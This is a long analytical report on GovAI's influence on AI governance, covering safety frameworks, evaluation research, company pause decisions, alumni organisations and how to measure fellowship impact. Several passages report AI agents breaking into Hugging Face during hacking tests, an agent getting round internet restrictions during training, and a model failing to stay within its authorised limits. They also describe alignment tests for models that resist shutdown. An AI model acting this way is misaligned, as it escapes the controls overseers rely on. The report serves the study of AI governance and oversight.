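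This work is closer to what GovAI teaches than most of the testing at UK AISI is. An undated DeepMind hiring notice for the team asked for a PhD or equivalent experience and welcomed political scientists, historians, economists and philosophers. In a comment below it, a leader of DeepMind's technical safety work said he wanted the two groups to design rules and technical safeguards together.

The team's work led to Google DeepMind's safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced the first version that May in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. According to the forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, the company defined seven "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would reach the first autonomy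 level, for example, if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

Google DeepMind then planned to test for warning signs each time a model's effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further training. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. The warning signs had to appear early enough that a model would not pass a critical level between tests. The post's author thought the six-page policy did too little, as the title shows, and urged readers to compare it with Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

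People from GovAI's circle can be credited or blamed for their part in this framework because Google DeepMind published their names. Dafoe helped announce the first version. Google DeepMind (2025) named Barnhart among five people who developed the next one, and Dafoe among nine who led the work. That September, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version, which covered more kinds of risk, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Dafoe did not sign that announcement, though he may still have had a part in the new version.

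### How a governance idea became company practice

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), which Dafoe co-wrote with 20 others, described a similar procedure a year before the first framework. It proposed that developers test their models for the ability and the inclination to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a war between states.

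They divided the tests into two kinds. Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a model *could* cause such harm, for instance by finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The paper lists nine of these capabilities, including deceiving people, acquiring weapons and building other AI systems. Alignment evaluations measure whether a model *would* use its abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting attempts to shut it down.

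The results were supposed to affect decisions at each stage:

1. Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller or earlier models and forecasts what the new one will be able to do.
2. During training, it repeats the tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying enough, it delays or pauses the run.
3. Before release, it decides whether the model is safe to offer and with what restrictions, after outside researchers and auditors have also examined it.
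4. After release, it widens access gradually and keeps testing, because users will find uses that nobody predicted.

Shevlane and colleagues also warned developers against changing a model just enough to improve its score without fixing the underlying problem. They recommended that companies avoid firm promises to customers and investors about release dates, since such promises make it harder to stop.

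The author list shows how close GovAI and the developers were by then. Thirteen of the 21 worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Two, Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung, worked for GovAI, and GovAI's website now lists another four, including Shevlane, Leung and Dafoe, as affiliates.

Dangerous capability evaluations later became common in developers' policies. *Common elements*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, covers the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also mentions Magic, a smaller company that committed to testing advanced coding models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them.

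The paper acknowledged that work on such evaluations was already under way, and it cited earlier work at OpenAI and elsewhere. Companies did not adopt its whole plan. Google DeepMind's seven critical levels in 2024 concerned what a model could do, which is only the first of the paper's two kinds of test. But the connection between the paper and Google DeepMind's policy is unusually direct, since Dafoe helped write the paper and then helped lead the work on the policy.

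The paper also shows how company employment might influence research without anybody saying anything false. It leaves out "structural" risks, which depend on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces. There was a good reason for this, since testing a model reveals little about such risks. But a research programme built around tests will tend to find problems that a developer can fix while continuing to build. A group with no company employees might have spent more time on whether to build the models at all.

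### The case for being inside

Dafoe defends his move by pointing out that companies make many of the important decisions. He told 80,000 Hours that he was already informally advising two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, before he left GovAI. He thought he could be more useful as an employee because he would understand the decisions they faced and could advise many more people. He also argued that at turning points in history, a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the few people present when decisions are made.

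His second reason was that it is worth strengthening decision-makers who have good judgement and take safety seriously, and he considers Hassabis and Legg extremely impressive on both counts. He may well be right, but this reason makes the independence problem worse, because somebody who joins a company partly to strengthen its leaders is badly placed to tell the public when those leaders are wrong.

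Dafoe's academic work also gives a reason to doubt how much an insider can achieve. His early research was on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops in ways people can barely control. In the same interview, he accepted that new technology only gives people an option, but added that military and economic competition then pushes them to take it. Once one group gains an advantage from the technology, the others have to follow or lose out. If the same is true of AI companies, an adviser at one of them may win an argument and still see the company do what its rivals are doing.

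Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of very advanced AI and helped develop its 2025 framework, described a similar difficulty in a December 2025 interview with Wiblin. He argued that getting safety work done within a company's competing constraints is harder than knowing what work to do. This supports Dafoe's view that companies need capable people inside. But Shah also thought the safety community should stop pursuing company commitments and pre-release tests, which Shevlane, Dafoe and their co-authors had promoted, and put more effort into expert oversight and AI governance.

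### Two decisions in 2026

Anthropic's decision to weaken its own commitment is a good example of the pressure Dafoe described. In February 2026 the company rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

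The revision shows that a written safety policy can be weaker than it looks, because the company that wrote it can change it. Neither le Roux nor Bluemke has a documented part in the revision, so it does not show that people from GovAI failed. Anthropic also did not give up pausing altogether. In August 2026, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

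GovAI's researchers had already criticised similar reasoning in 2025, when they analysed company policies that assess risk relative to competitors. They raised concerns about letting a company lower its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model. The cases are not identical, since the 2025 analysis concerned safeguards and the new reasoning concerns pausing. Still, GovAI's ties to Anthropic did not stop its researchers from criticising an approach that developers had an obvious interest in keeping.

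OpenAI did pause some of its work in 2026, but only after incidents involving its AI agents. In July, agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, an agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI afterwards announced a broader pause, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

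The same month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Holding back a model because of the developer's own test results is very close to what Shevlane and colleagues had recommended three years earlier.

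Leung, Brundage and O'Keefe had all left OpenAI by the time of that decision, and the fellows who joined by early 2024 have no documented role in it, so it should not be credited to GovAI's alumni. The decisions at both companies do support Dafoe's premise. The companies themselves chose to drop a pledge, stop a training run or shelve a model, and it matters who works there when such choices are made. These cases don't show whether people trained in AI governance choose better than their colleagues would have.

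### Can GovAI itself stay independent?

The more important worry is that GovAI's ties to the developers affect the people who stay at GovAI, because governments go to them for independent advice. People don't expect the same neutrality from Google DeepMind's employees when they discuss their own company.

This was also the forum reader's objection to Dafoe's planned dual role. In *Will GovAI in its new form continue to deal with the topic*, the reader pointed out that GovAI's research agenda included how states might control AI companies. Such controls could affect the share price of Alphabet, DeepMind's owner. The reader withdrew an initial claim that Alphabet was obliged to maximise its share price, but noted that the company requires its directors and most senior managers to own a lot of its shares. The reader also recommended an interview about research comparing the technology industry's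 influence on universities with that of tobacco companies.

A team member replied that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the decision, and gave the example of ranking AI companies by how responsible they were.

GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* requires anyone with a moderate or strong conflict to stay out of the decision, and anyone with a strong one to also avoid giving opinions that might bias it. The director has the final say on most matters. GovAI does not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organisations, and it will refuse any donation that it believes might compromise its work. The published text is old, dating from when Dafoe still chaired GovAI's advisers.

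The example in the forum reply soon became realistic. In 2024 GovAI's researchers designed a rubric for grading developers' safety frameworks. Google DeepMind introduced its framework that May. Dafoe was one of its public authors, and he left GovAI's board the same year. Under the rules, he should have had no say in the rubric while he was on the board. There is no evidence that he interfered, but outsiders cannot check how GovAI applied the rules.

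Formal ties to developers have weakened since then. According to their profiles, none of the four directors GovAI listed in late November 2026 worked for an AI developer. Of the 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows on the same page, four worked at Google DeepMind and none at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

At the same time, GovAI has begun to work more closely with companies. One of its main activities in 2025 was advising frontier AI developers on their safety frameworks. Its researchers commented on the frameworks and helped policymakers understand them. In 2026, GovAI wants to give developers better advice, much of it probably about complying with new laws in California, New York and the European Union. It does not name the companies it advises or describe what they changed as a result, so its claim that leading companies drew on its work for their frameworks is hard to check.

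GovAI helps companies write their policies, has designed a way of grading those policies, and explains them to officials who may regulate the companies. These roles can conflict. A researcher who has suggested improvements to a framework may be too generous when judging the result. A company can also mention GovAI's advice to make its policy look more credible, even if it ignored the advice. But researchers who never speak to developers may recommend rules that nobody can carry out. Publishing a list of the companies it advises, and the advice itself where possible, would let GovAI reduce these conflicts while keeping most of the benefit of talking to developers.

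GovAI's research so far does not seem to avoid positions that might annoy AI companies. In 2025 its researchers worked out how independent reviewers could check whether developers keep to their own frameworks. In 2023 several of them co-wrote a paper on regulating frontier AI with Leung, Brundage and O'Keefe. GovAI's summary describes self-regulation as only a first step, and the options in the paper include licences for frontier models and enforcement powers for regulators.

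A sceptic could reply that licences suit large companies, which can afford the lawyers, and keep smaller rivals out. GovAI's 2023 report on open-source models is open to the same suspicion. It argued that some highly capable models might be too dangerous to release for anyone to download, which suits companies that sell access to models they keep private. But a conclusion can suit the industry and still be true, so whether GovAI's findings please companies is a poor test of bias, and the arguments have to be judged one at a time.

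GovAI's rules are weakest on future jobs. They cover people who already have a conflict, such as a board member with a company salary. A fellow who hopes to work at Google DeepMind next year has no conflict under these rules, yet may hesitate before publishing a harsh assessment of its safety framework. Many fellows must be in a similar position, whether they hope to work for a company, a think tank or a government. GovAI could reduce the problem with little effort by asking researchers to disclose job applications to organisations they are writing about, and moving them to another subject while an application is open.

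## Which think tanks, universities and new organisations did they join or found?

GovAI alumni have joined think tanks in Britain and the United States, and a former Research Scholar co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss extreme risks from AI. Two other young organisations, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), had founders with ties to GovAI, but neither grew out of its training programmes. Some professors associated with GovAI were never its trainees either, so a list of impressive names can exaggerate its record.

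### Think tanks

Elizabeth Seger, a former Research Scholar at GovAI, is now a Senior Policy Advisor at the Tony Blair Institute, according to GovAI's website. In between, she probably worked at Demos, another London think tank. GovAI reported in 2024 that one of its first Research Scholars led a team at Demos, but did not name the person. Seger's research would have suited Demos, which has a long-standing interest in democracy. She was lead author of GovAI's 2023 report on open-source models and of a paper on what people mean by "democratising AI".

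Amelia Michael, a Research Scholar in 2025, also went to a think tank, the Center for Technology and Statecraft, where she now studies robotics policy. At GovAI she compared the cost of building and running a large data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates. The totals were similar, so lower costs probably do not explain why American companies want to build in the Emirates. Her estimates were provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre of that size there. Since she changed subject, the general research skills she practised at GovAI are probably more useful to her new employer than what she learned about data centres.

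Seasonal Fellows have joined think tanks with very different outlooks. By early 2024 at least one had gone to the AI Now Institute, an American research group known for criticising big technology companies and the harm AI already does. In 2025 at least one joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank in Washington. This is weak evidence against the worry that everyone who trains at GovAI comes out with the same priorities. GovAI doesn't give the fellows' names or views, and they may have held those views before they arrived.

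The Foundation for American Innovation has other links to this network. In 2025 it published work by GovAI researchers on how the US Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs. It has also hosted Horizon fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). So GovAI's ideas could reach the think tank even if it had never hired a GovAI fellow.

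### Universities

Jeffrey Ding, Baobao Zhang and Robert Trager are political scientists with ties to GovAI, but it isn't clear that GovAI trained any of them. Ding, a GovAI board member who teaches at George Washington University, studies how technologies spread through economies. GovAI published a 2023 paper he wrote with Jenny Xiao on China's large language models. Zhang is an associate professor at Syracuse University's Maxwell School, and GovAI lists her only as an affiliate.

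Trager is still GovAI's International Governance Lead, so he is not an alumnus. He was already well established when he came to Oxford, having been a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and held faculty positions at Yale, according to Just Security's *Robert Trager*. His work for GovAI counts in favour of its research network, but GovAI can hardly be credited with launching his career.

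Trager works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an Oxford research group outside the Faculty of Philosophy, which used to house GovAI. Andrew Sutton, another GovAI affiliate, is a visiting fellow at the initiative and is developing its work on AI governance and the financial system.

### People who moved to other fields

According to GovAI, most former fellows who have not settled into AI governance after a year are in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, including technical AI safety. Many have therefore not abandoned the subject, and some of the students may return to it.

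Luca Righetti, a GovAI staff member, started its threat modelling team in 2025, then gave up leading it to do "more hands-on biosecurity work". His last project had been about how AI might help a lone attacker cause an epidemic. He estimated that if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and reached similar middle estimates, though all were very uncertain.

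Righetti's move looks more like a response to his findings than a break with GovAI. People who came to disagree with GovAI would be harder to find, because annual reports tend to mention alumni who took impressive jobs and leave out those who lost interest or changed their minds.

### The Safe AI Forum

GovAI reported in 2024 that another of its first Research Scholars had founded an organisation for dialogue on AI governance between American and Chinese researchers. This is almost certainly Fynn Heide, executive director of the Safe AI Forum. SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025), a profile from a Singaporean AI conference, confirms that he was a GovAI Research Scholar and studied AI progress and policy in China. Before joining GovAI, he had researched Chinese technology policy at three other organisations.

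GovAI gave him time to think about how such dialogues should work. In October 2023, while still a Scholar, he published the report *International AI safety dialogues* with two researchers from IAPS (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). They drew lessons from earlier events and from track II diplomacy (unofficial talks between people who do not negotiate for their governments). They concluded that dialogues between countries were a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and recommended practices for organisers.

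According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in Oxford, and then co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The Forum began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit that acted as its fiscal sponsor, as Effective Ventures did for GovAI. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that the Forum had become fully independent, with FAR.AI's chief executive on its board.

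Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, attended the third dialogue, in Venice. The participants called for emergency preparations to avert catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 and influenced several arms control treaties, so the comparison is very generous to a young series of meetings. Getting eminent scientists from rival countries to sign a joint warning is useful, but persuading their governments to act on it is harder.

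### The Horizon Institute

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical expertise, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and pays them to work in the US government or at think tanks. Its co-founder and first executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, had a loose connection to GovAI. His profile at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology lists him as a GovAI research affiliate and doctoral scholar. Lawfare's page on him also lists him as a GovAI affiliate, but places his doctoral studies at Yale.

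In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot traces the idea for Horizon not to GovAI but to 2019, when he was recruiting staff for the Georgetown centre. He met people who understood the technology well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Horizon tries to make the technical people easier to hire, whereas GovAI's Policy Program teaches AI to people who already work in policy.

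Horizon's fellowship has three stages:

1. Fellows spend about ten weeks in part-time training, mostly online, on how policy is made and how to write for policymakers.
2. They talk to government offices and think tanks until both sides agree on a match.
3. They work there full time for one or two years while Horizon pays them.

Standard fellows now receive a base salary of $130,000, up from $105,000 in 2023, and senior fellows receive at least $190,000. Past hosts include the Department of Commerce, the Senate Commerce Committee and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Fellows spend far more time inside an institution than they would during GovAI's twelve weeks of research. Critics see a conflict of interest when private donors pay for congressional staff.

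Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review for donors, reports that Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows and that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Fellows interviewed for the review said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but according to the review it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence. Horizon selects people willing to accept government salaries in the long run, so its retention rate would be high even if the training added little.

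Open Philanthropy helped create Horizon much more directly than GovAI did. It incubated the fellowship, gave almost $3 million for the first class of fellows in 2022, and then made grants to launch the independent institute. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of American tax filings, lists $30.1 million in donations from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave 39% of that. Another 58% came through three charities that manage giving accounts for other people, so the filings do not show the original donors.

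### The Institute for Law & AI

The case for calling LawAI a GovAI offshoot is even weaker. LawAI began as the Legal Priorities Project, whose founders wanted legal researchers to work on the most pressing problems, especially the protection of future generations. The project's launch post traces the idea to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018 and names four founding team members: Christoph Winter, Eric Martínez, Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Schuett. Only O'Keefe was affiliated with GovAI, and he also worked at OpenAI.

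Schuett, who now uses the surname Freund, helped found the project before joining GovAI, where he now leads the risk management team. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* gives Winter and Martínez the main credit for founding it, with help from O'Keefe and Freund. The group looked into problems such as pandemic preparedness before it settled on AI.

LawAI's first funding came from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, on the recommendation of Effective Giving, which advises donors. LawAI now does legal research, advises governments and companies, and runs fellowships and events. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its core team grew from 20 to 28 in 2025, and its research fellowship received 9.5 times as many applications as the year before. Winter, its director, advised the European AI Office on legal aspects of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

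LawAI has also hired from GovAI, which named it as a destination for its 2025 fellows. LawAI would exist even without hiring GovAI alumni.

### How much credit should GovAI get for founders?

The three organisations differ a good deal in what they owe to GovAI:

| Organisation | Founder's link to GovAI | Others with a claim to credit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum | Heide, former Research Scholar | Conor McGurk, FAR.AI |
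| Horizon Institute | Zwetsloot, research affiliate | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Open Philanthropy |
| LawAI | O'Keefe, affiliated with GovAI when he co-founded it | Winter, Martínez and Freund, the Harvard group, Ben Delo |

Founders matter because they can train or employ many other people. Perhaps 43 of GovAI's fellows from 2022 to 2024 had a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. Counting the first 50 fellows of Horizon, which has a founder loosely affiliated with GovAI, would more than double that number.

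A fairer method is to estimate how much GovAI changed the chance that the organisation would exist, and how much difference the organisation made to the people it trained. Suppose GovAI made Zwetsloot 10 percentage points more likely to start Horizon, and half of the 50 fellows would not have worked in policy without Horizon. GovAI's expected contribution would be 50 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5 additional people in policy. If GovAI raised the chance by only one percentage point, the figure would be 0.25. These inputs are invented, but almost any plausible ones give a figure far below 50.

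Crediting GovAI with Horizon's placements while counting only GovAI's budget would also overstate GovAI's cost-effectiveness. In three years, donors gave Horizon almost twice the $16.5 million that Open Philanthropy is known to have given GovAI and its predecessors. Good Ventures funded both organisations, so if it did this, it would count the same placements as a return on two sets of grants.

The total would also count some people twice. GovAI says that 2025 fellows went on to the Safe AI Forum. Anyone who credits GovAI with Heide and all his employees, and then adds its fellows' jobs, counts those fellows twice. Heide also mentors at MATS, another training programme (MATS's *Fynn Heide*), so its trainees could be counted in both MATS's total and his.

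But it would also be wrong to leave founders out, or to count each as one more person with a job. Heide has probably had more effect by starting the Forum than he would have as a junior analyst at an existing think tank. A funder that practises hits-based giving should expect people like him to account for much of the return. Founders can also do more harm than ordinary employees, because their mistaken assumptions may shape everyone the organisation hires.

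GovAI would have a stronger claim to credit for any organisation that comes out of its Entrepreneur-in-Residence post, because it would have chosen the founder to start an organisation and arranged the first funding. That claim would still depend on whether the founder had another offer of support.

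## How much of this would have happened without GovAI?

Nobody knows how much of this GovAI caused, because nobody has published a comparison between its fellows and similar people who missed out. GovAI's own figures show that about 60% of its fellowship alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they leave, and that former fellows think the programme helped their careers a great deal. But the 60% includes people who would have found such jobs anyway, and the former fellows are guessing what they would have done without the programme.

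The counterfactual effect of a programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a lawyer finishes GovAI's fellowship and joins UK AISI. The effect is large if she would otherwise have stayed in company law, and small if she would have joined the institute six months later. If the institute had offered her the job before the fellowship, GovAI changed at most how well she does it.

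### What GovAI reports

In its 2025 annual report, GovAI attributes the 60% figure to "recent data" without giving the number of people or naming the cohorts. The figure cannot include the 2025 fellows, who had left less than a year before the report came out. GovAI hosted 72 fellows from 2022 to 2024, so the figure is probably based on fewer than a hundred people. GovAI also does not define what counts as a longer-term job or explain how it treated alumni it could not trace.

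The average respondent to GovAI's 2024 alumni survey estimated that the fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and increased their impact by 50%. GovAI calls this its first comprehensive alumni survey, but its report leaves out the number of respondents, the response rate and the wording of the questions.

An average can also hide large differences between people. If eight people out of ten estimate a 10% increase in impact and the other two estimate 210%, the average is 50%, although most of them noticed little change. There is also no agreed unit for impact, so one person might think of papers and another of influence over a single law. The estimates of added impact and of how much earlier people started their careers may overlap too, since someone who starts a year early will have done more by any given date.

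MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, publishes more detail. It reports that 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46%, answered a survey in 2024. Of these, 78% were working on making AI systems do what people intend or on keeping them under control, including 29% who were doing independent research. Because so many alumni didn't answer, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others did such work, to 90%, if all of them did.

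MATS ran another survey in 2025, with 123 respondents. MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and that their views of what the programme did for them are not a controlled estimate. It treats the survey as evidence about the upper limit of the programme's impact, and GovAI's survey should be read with the same caution.

The MATS respondents most often said they had been helped by better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three, like the contacts that GovAI's alumni stressed, could simply help someone beat an equally good candidate to a job. Some of the benefit that alumni report may therefore come from taking jobs that people outside the programme would otherwise have got.

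Self-reports are more useful when they describe a specific change. One alumnus quoted by the ERA Fellowship says that advice from its staff, speakers and other fellows led them to focus on getting a piece of research to people at frontier AI companies. An evaluator could check that account against the researchers' earlier plans, but could not check a self-reported 50% increase in impact.

The average estimate of one year counts somewhat against GovAI, because it suggests that many respondents expected to enter AI governance anyway, only later. The fellowship did much more for any fellow who would otherwise never have entered the field, but it is hard to know how such a person would answer a question about acceleration.

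### Would the fellows have succeeded anyway?

People who can get through GovAI's selection probably have other options. A twelve-week programme that selected them but did nothing to help them would still have impressive alumni.

This problem is called selection. The next table shows how much it matters, assuming that 60% of the 81 fellows from 2025 end up in longer-term AI governance jobs. The percentages in the left-hand column are invented.

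| Fellows who would have had such jobs anyway | Difference GovAI made | Additional people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 percentage points | About 40 |
| 30% | 30 percentage points | About 24 |
| 45% | 15 percentage points | About 12 |
| 55% | 5 percentage points | About 4 |

GovAI's published figures are compatible with every row. They would also look the same if GovAI had become better at choosing people without changing its training, because a stronger intake alone raises the placement rate.

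Some evidence suggests that GovAI brings in new people. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay analysed 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine AI safety and governance programmes. Of the 118 GovAI fellows, only 15 had done another such fellowship beforehand. Clay takes the similarly low share across all nine programmes as a sign that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the usual route. However, he found these people through LinkedIn, where fellows may leave out less prestigious programmes. People can also have years of relevant experience without having done a fellowship.

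GovAI probably made more difference to its early fellows than it does to recent ones. In 2022 there were few organised ways into AI governance, and IAPS did not run its first fellowship until 2024. Someone GovAI rejects today can apply to several other programmes, and public interest in AI has grown so much that many people no longer need a small research centre to draw their attention to it.

The other programmes are also competitive. If GovAI closed and one of its fellows went to IAPS instead, the fellow would lose little, but whoever would have had that place at IAPS would miss out. Closing GovAI would therefore remove about 100 training places a year from the field, even if nearly all of its own fellows found places elsewhere.

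How much those places matter depends on whether the field is short of qualified people or jobs. If employers have vacancies they cannot fill, training another 100 people increases the amount of work the field does. If there are many good candidates for every job, training more people mostly changes who gets hired. GovAI argues that key institutions, especially government bodies, are short of expertise. Clay's data contain weak evidence against this, since about 10% of the GovAI group did another fellowship afterwards. Some of them may have struggled to find a job, though others may have needed six months of training instead of three.

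### People who just missed a place

The best practical way to measure the fellowship's effect would be to compare fellows who narrowly got in with applicants who narrowly didn't. If GovAI has 27 places, the candidates it ranks 27th and 28th are probably much alike, but only one gets the fellowship. A researcher could follow many such pairs for a few years and compare how many people in each group work in AI governance. Because the groups were nearly equal at the start, most of any later difference would come from the programme.

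No AI safety training programme seems to have published such a study. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit by an evaluation specialist new to the field, covered 17 programmes, including MATS, the ERA Fellowship and Horizon. None of them published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. The audit did not cover GovAI, whose annual reports contain no such comparison either.

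Programmes already collect much of the necessary information when they select people. About 2,200 people applied for the MATS programme that ran in summer 2026. For applicants on its track for experimental research, MATS calculated a single score, weighting research skills at 50%, technical ability at 35% and soft skills at 15%. Roughly the top 600 reached a final stage, where mentors ranked them, and about 120 people received offers. Researchers could make a much sharper comparison with the mentors' final rankings than with the cut-off at 600. The cut-off would not work well because only about a fifth of the applicants above it got an offer, and those just above it presumably had an even smaller chance. GovAI could use its own work tests and interviews in the same way as the mentors' rankings.

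The main obstacle is the small number of people near the cut-off. Suppose a study followed 50 people who narrowly got in and 50 who narrowly missed, and found that 60% of the fellows and 45% of the others had jobs in AI governance. The difference is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −4 to 34 points, so the study could not rule out that the fellowship had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, it would need around 170 people in each group. If GovAI has about 25 fellows a year who were close to the cut-off, reaching that number would take about seven years. Several programmes could reach it sooner by pooling their data.

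Even a large study would leave some questions open:

- It would measure the effect on borderline candidates, who may gain more or less from the fellowship than the strongest ones.
- Some people might leave the field because a rejection discouraged them, which would make the fellowship look more helpful than it is.
- Many rejected applicants would do another fellowship. The study would then measure how much better GovAI is than the alternatives, while a funder who supports several programmes also wants to know what they achieve together.

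A lottery would also solve the problem that interviewers may notice something about the 27th candidate that does not appear in the scores. If GovAI identified, say, 40 candidates it could not confidently rank and drew 20 of them at random, the two groups would differ only by chance. This would do little to lower the quality of the people selected, since by its own judgement GovAI could not tell the candidates apart.

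### Counting the same person several times

Jamie Bernardi co-founded BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI and its governance. He also did GovAI's Seasonal Fellowship and was lead author on a GovAI paper about how society could adapt to advanced AI. In 2024 he joined the first fellowship at IAPS, where he studied how AI developers could give defence agencies early access to their models. He planned to look for a job in British AI policy afterwards. If he got one, GovAI and IAPS could both count him as a success, but someone who helped start a training organisation for the field would probably have worked in it without either fellowship.

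Vinay Hiremath, a software engineer in the same group of 12 IAPS fellows, moved in the opposite direction, accepting a job at GovAI to work on international policy and standards. Adding IAPS's placements to GovAI's staff numbers would count him twice.

Such cases are common enough to affect the totals. Clay found that 24 of the 118 people from GovAI (20%) had done at least one other fellowship. Thirteen had moved between GovAI and the ERA Fellowship, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and the Talos Network, which focuses on placing people in jobs. The true overlap may be larger, since people are less likely to list less selective programmes on LinkedIn.

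Credit for a placement is hard to divide between programmes. Suppose a woman does two fellowships and then gets a government job. If she needed both, each programme can truthfully claim a whole placement, and the claims add up to two. If either would have been enough, each programme has a counterfactual effect of zero, although together they got her the job. A funder who supports both should therefore ask what they achieved together for their combined cost, and never add up their separate claims.

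A placement can also be a bad result. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in his data, around 30 across all nine programmes, worked at frontier AI developers outside their safety teams. Someone who thinks these companies are moving too fast might consider those placements harmful. Clay's figures for current jobs are rough, because he produced them quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. Using the same method, he found that about 80% of alumni still worked in the field. This is consistent with GovAI's 60%, which covers only longer-term jobs in AI governance.

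### What other early grants produced

Another way to judge GovAI's effect is to look at similar grants made around the same time. If they had all produced as many people in important jobs, the growth of the field would explain more of GovAI's record than anything GovAI did.

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) received the grant most like the early ones to Dafoe. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records a grant of $1,536,222 in May 2017. Professors Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to hire two fellows for three years to do research and hold workshops on how to govern advanced AI. The grant was more than five times the size of the one Open Philanthropy gave Dafoe's project two months later, and larger than its three grants to his group before 2021 combined.

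The gift to UCLA Law had modest results in developing researchers. The UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *UCLA PULSE Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence, Law, and Policy 2018-2020*, a job advertisement, asked for candidates with a law degree or another advanced degree. UCLA Law's *The Science of Solid Policy* names one fellow, Elana Zeide. In March 2019, UCLA Law (2019) launched AI PULSE, an online collection of scholarship that opened with eight pieces from a 2018 workshop. If the school employed two fellows for three years as planned, the gift came to about $256,000 per fellow per year, which also covered the workshops and other research.

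UCLA had offered to produce scholarship, and it published some. But two academic posts could never lead to many careers, whereas GovAI later brought in a new group every few months. Parson and Re also had other subjects to teach and study, while Dafoe's group worked on AI governance full time. These differences suggest that GovAI's record depended on its people and methods, not just on early funding for the subject. Comparison with one disappointing case cannot prove this, especially as FHI's large grants also supported GovAI.

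Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in January 2019, over 46 times the total of its direct grants to GovAI before 2021. It argued in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that governments would face growing demands to act on AI, and that good advice could greatly affect the outcome. One of CSET's main goals was to prepare staff, students and others for important policy jobs.

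CSET first hired people whom officials already trusted, rather than training newcomers. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services, and its lead analyst had been a senior China specialist at the Central Intelligence Agency. Younger people then learned by working with them. According to The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, more than 70 Georgetown students helped with CSET's reports. By then, CSET had over 50 full-time staff, and former staff were working for the National Security Council, the White House's science and technology office and Congress.

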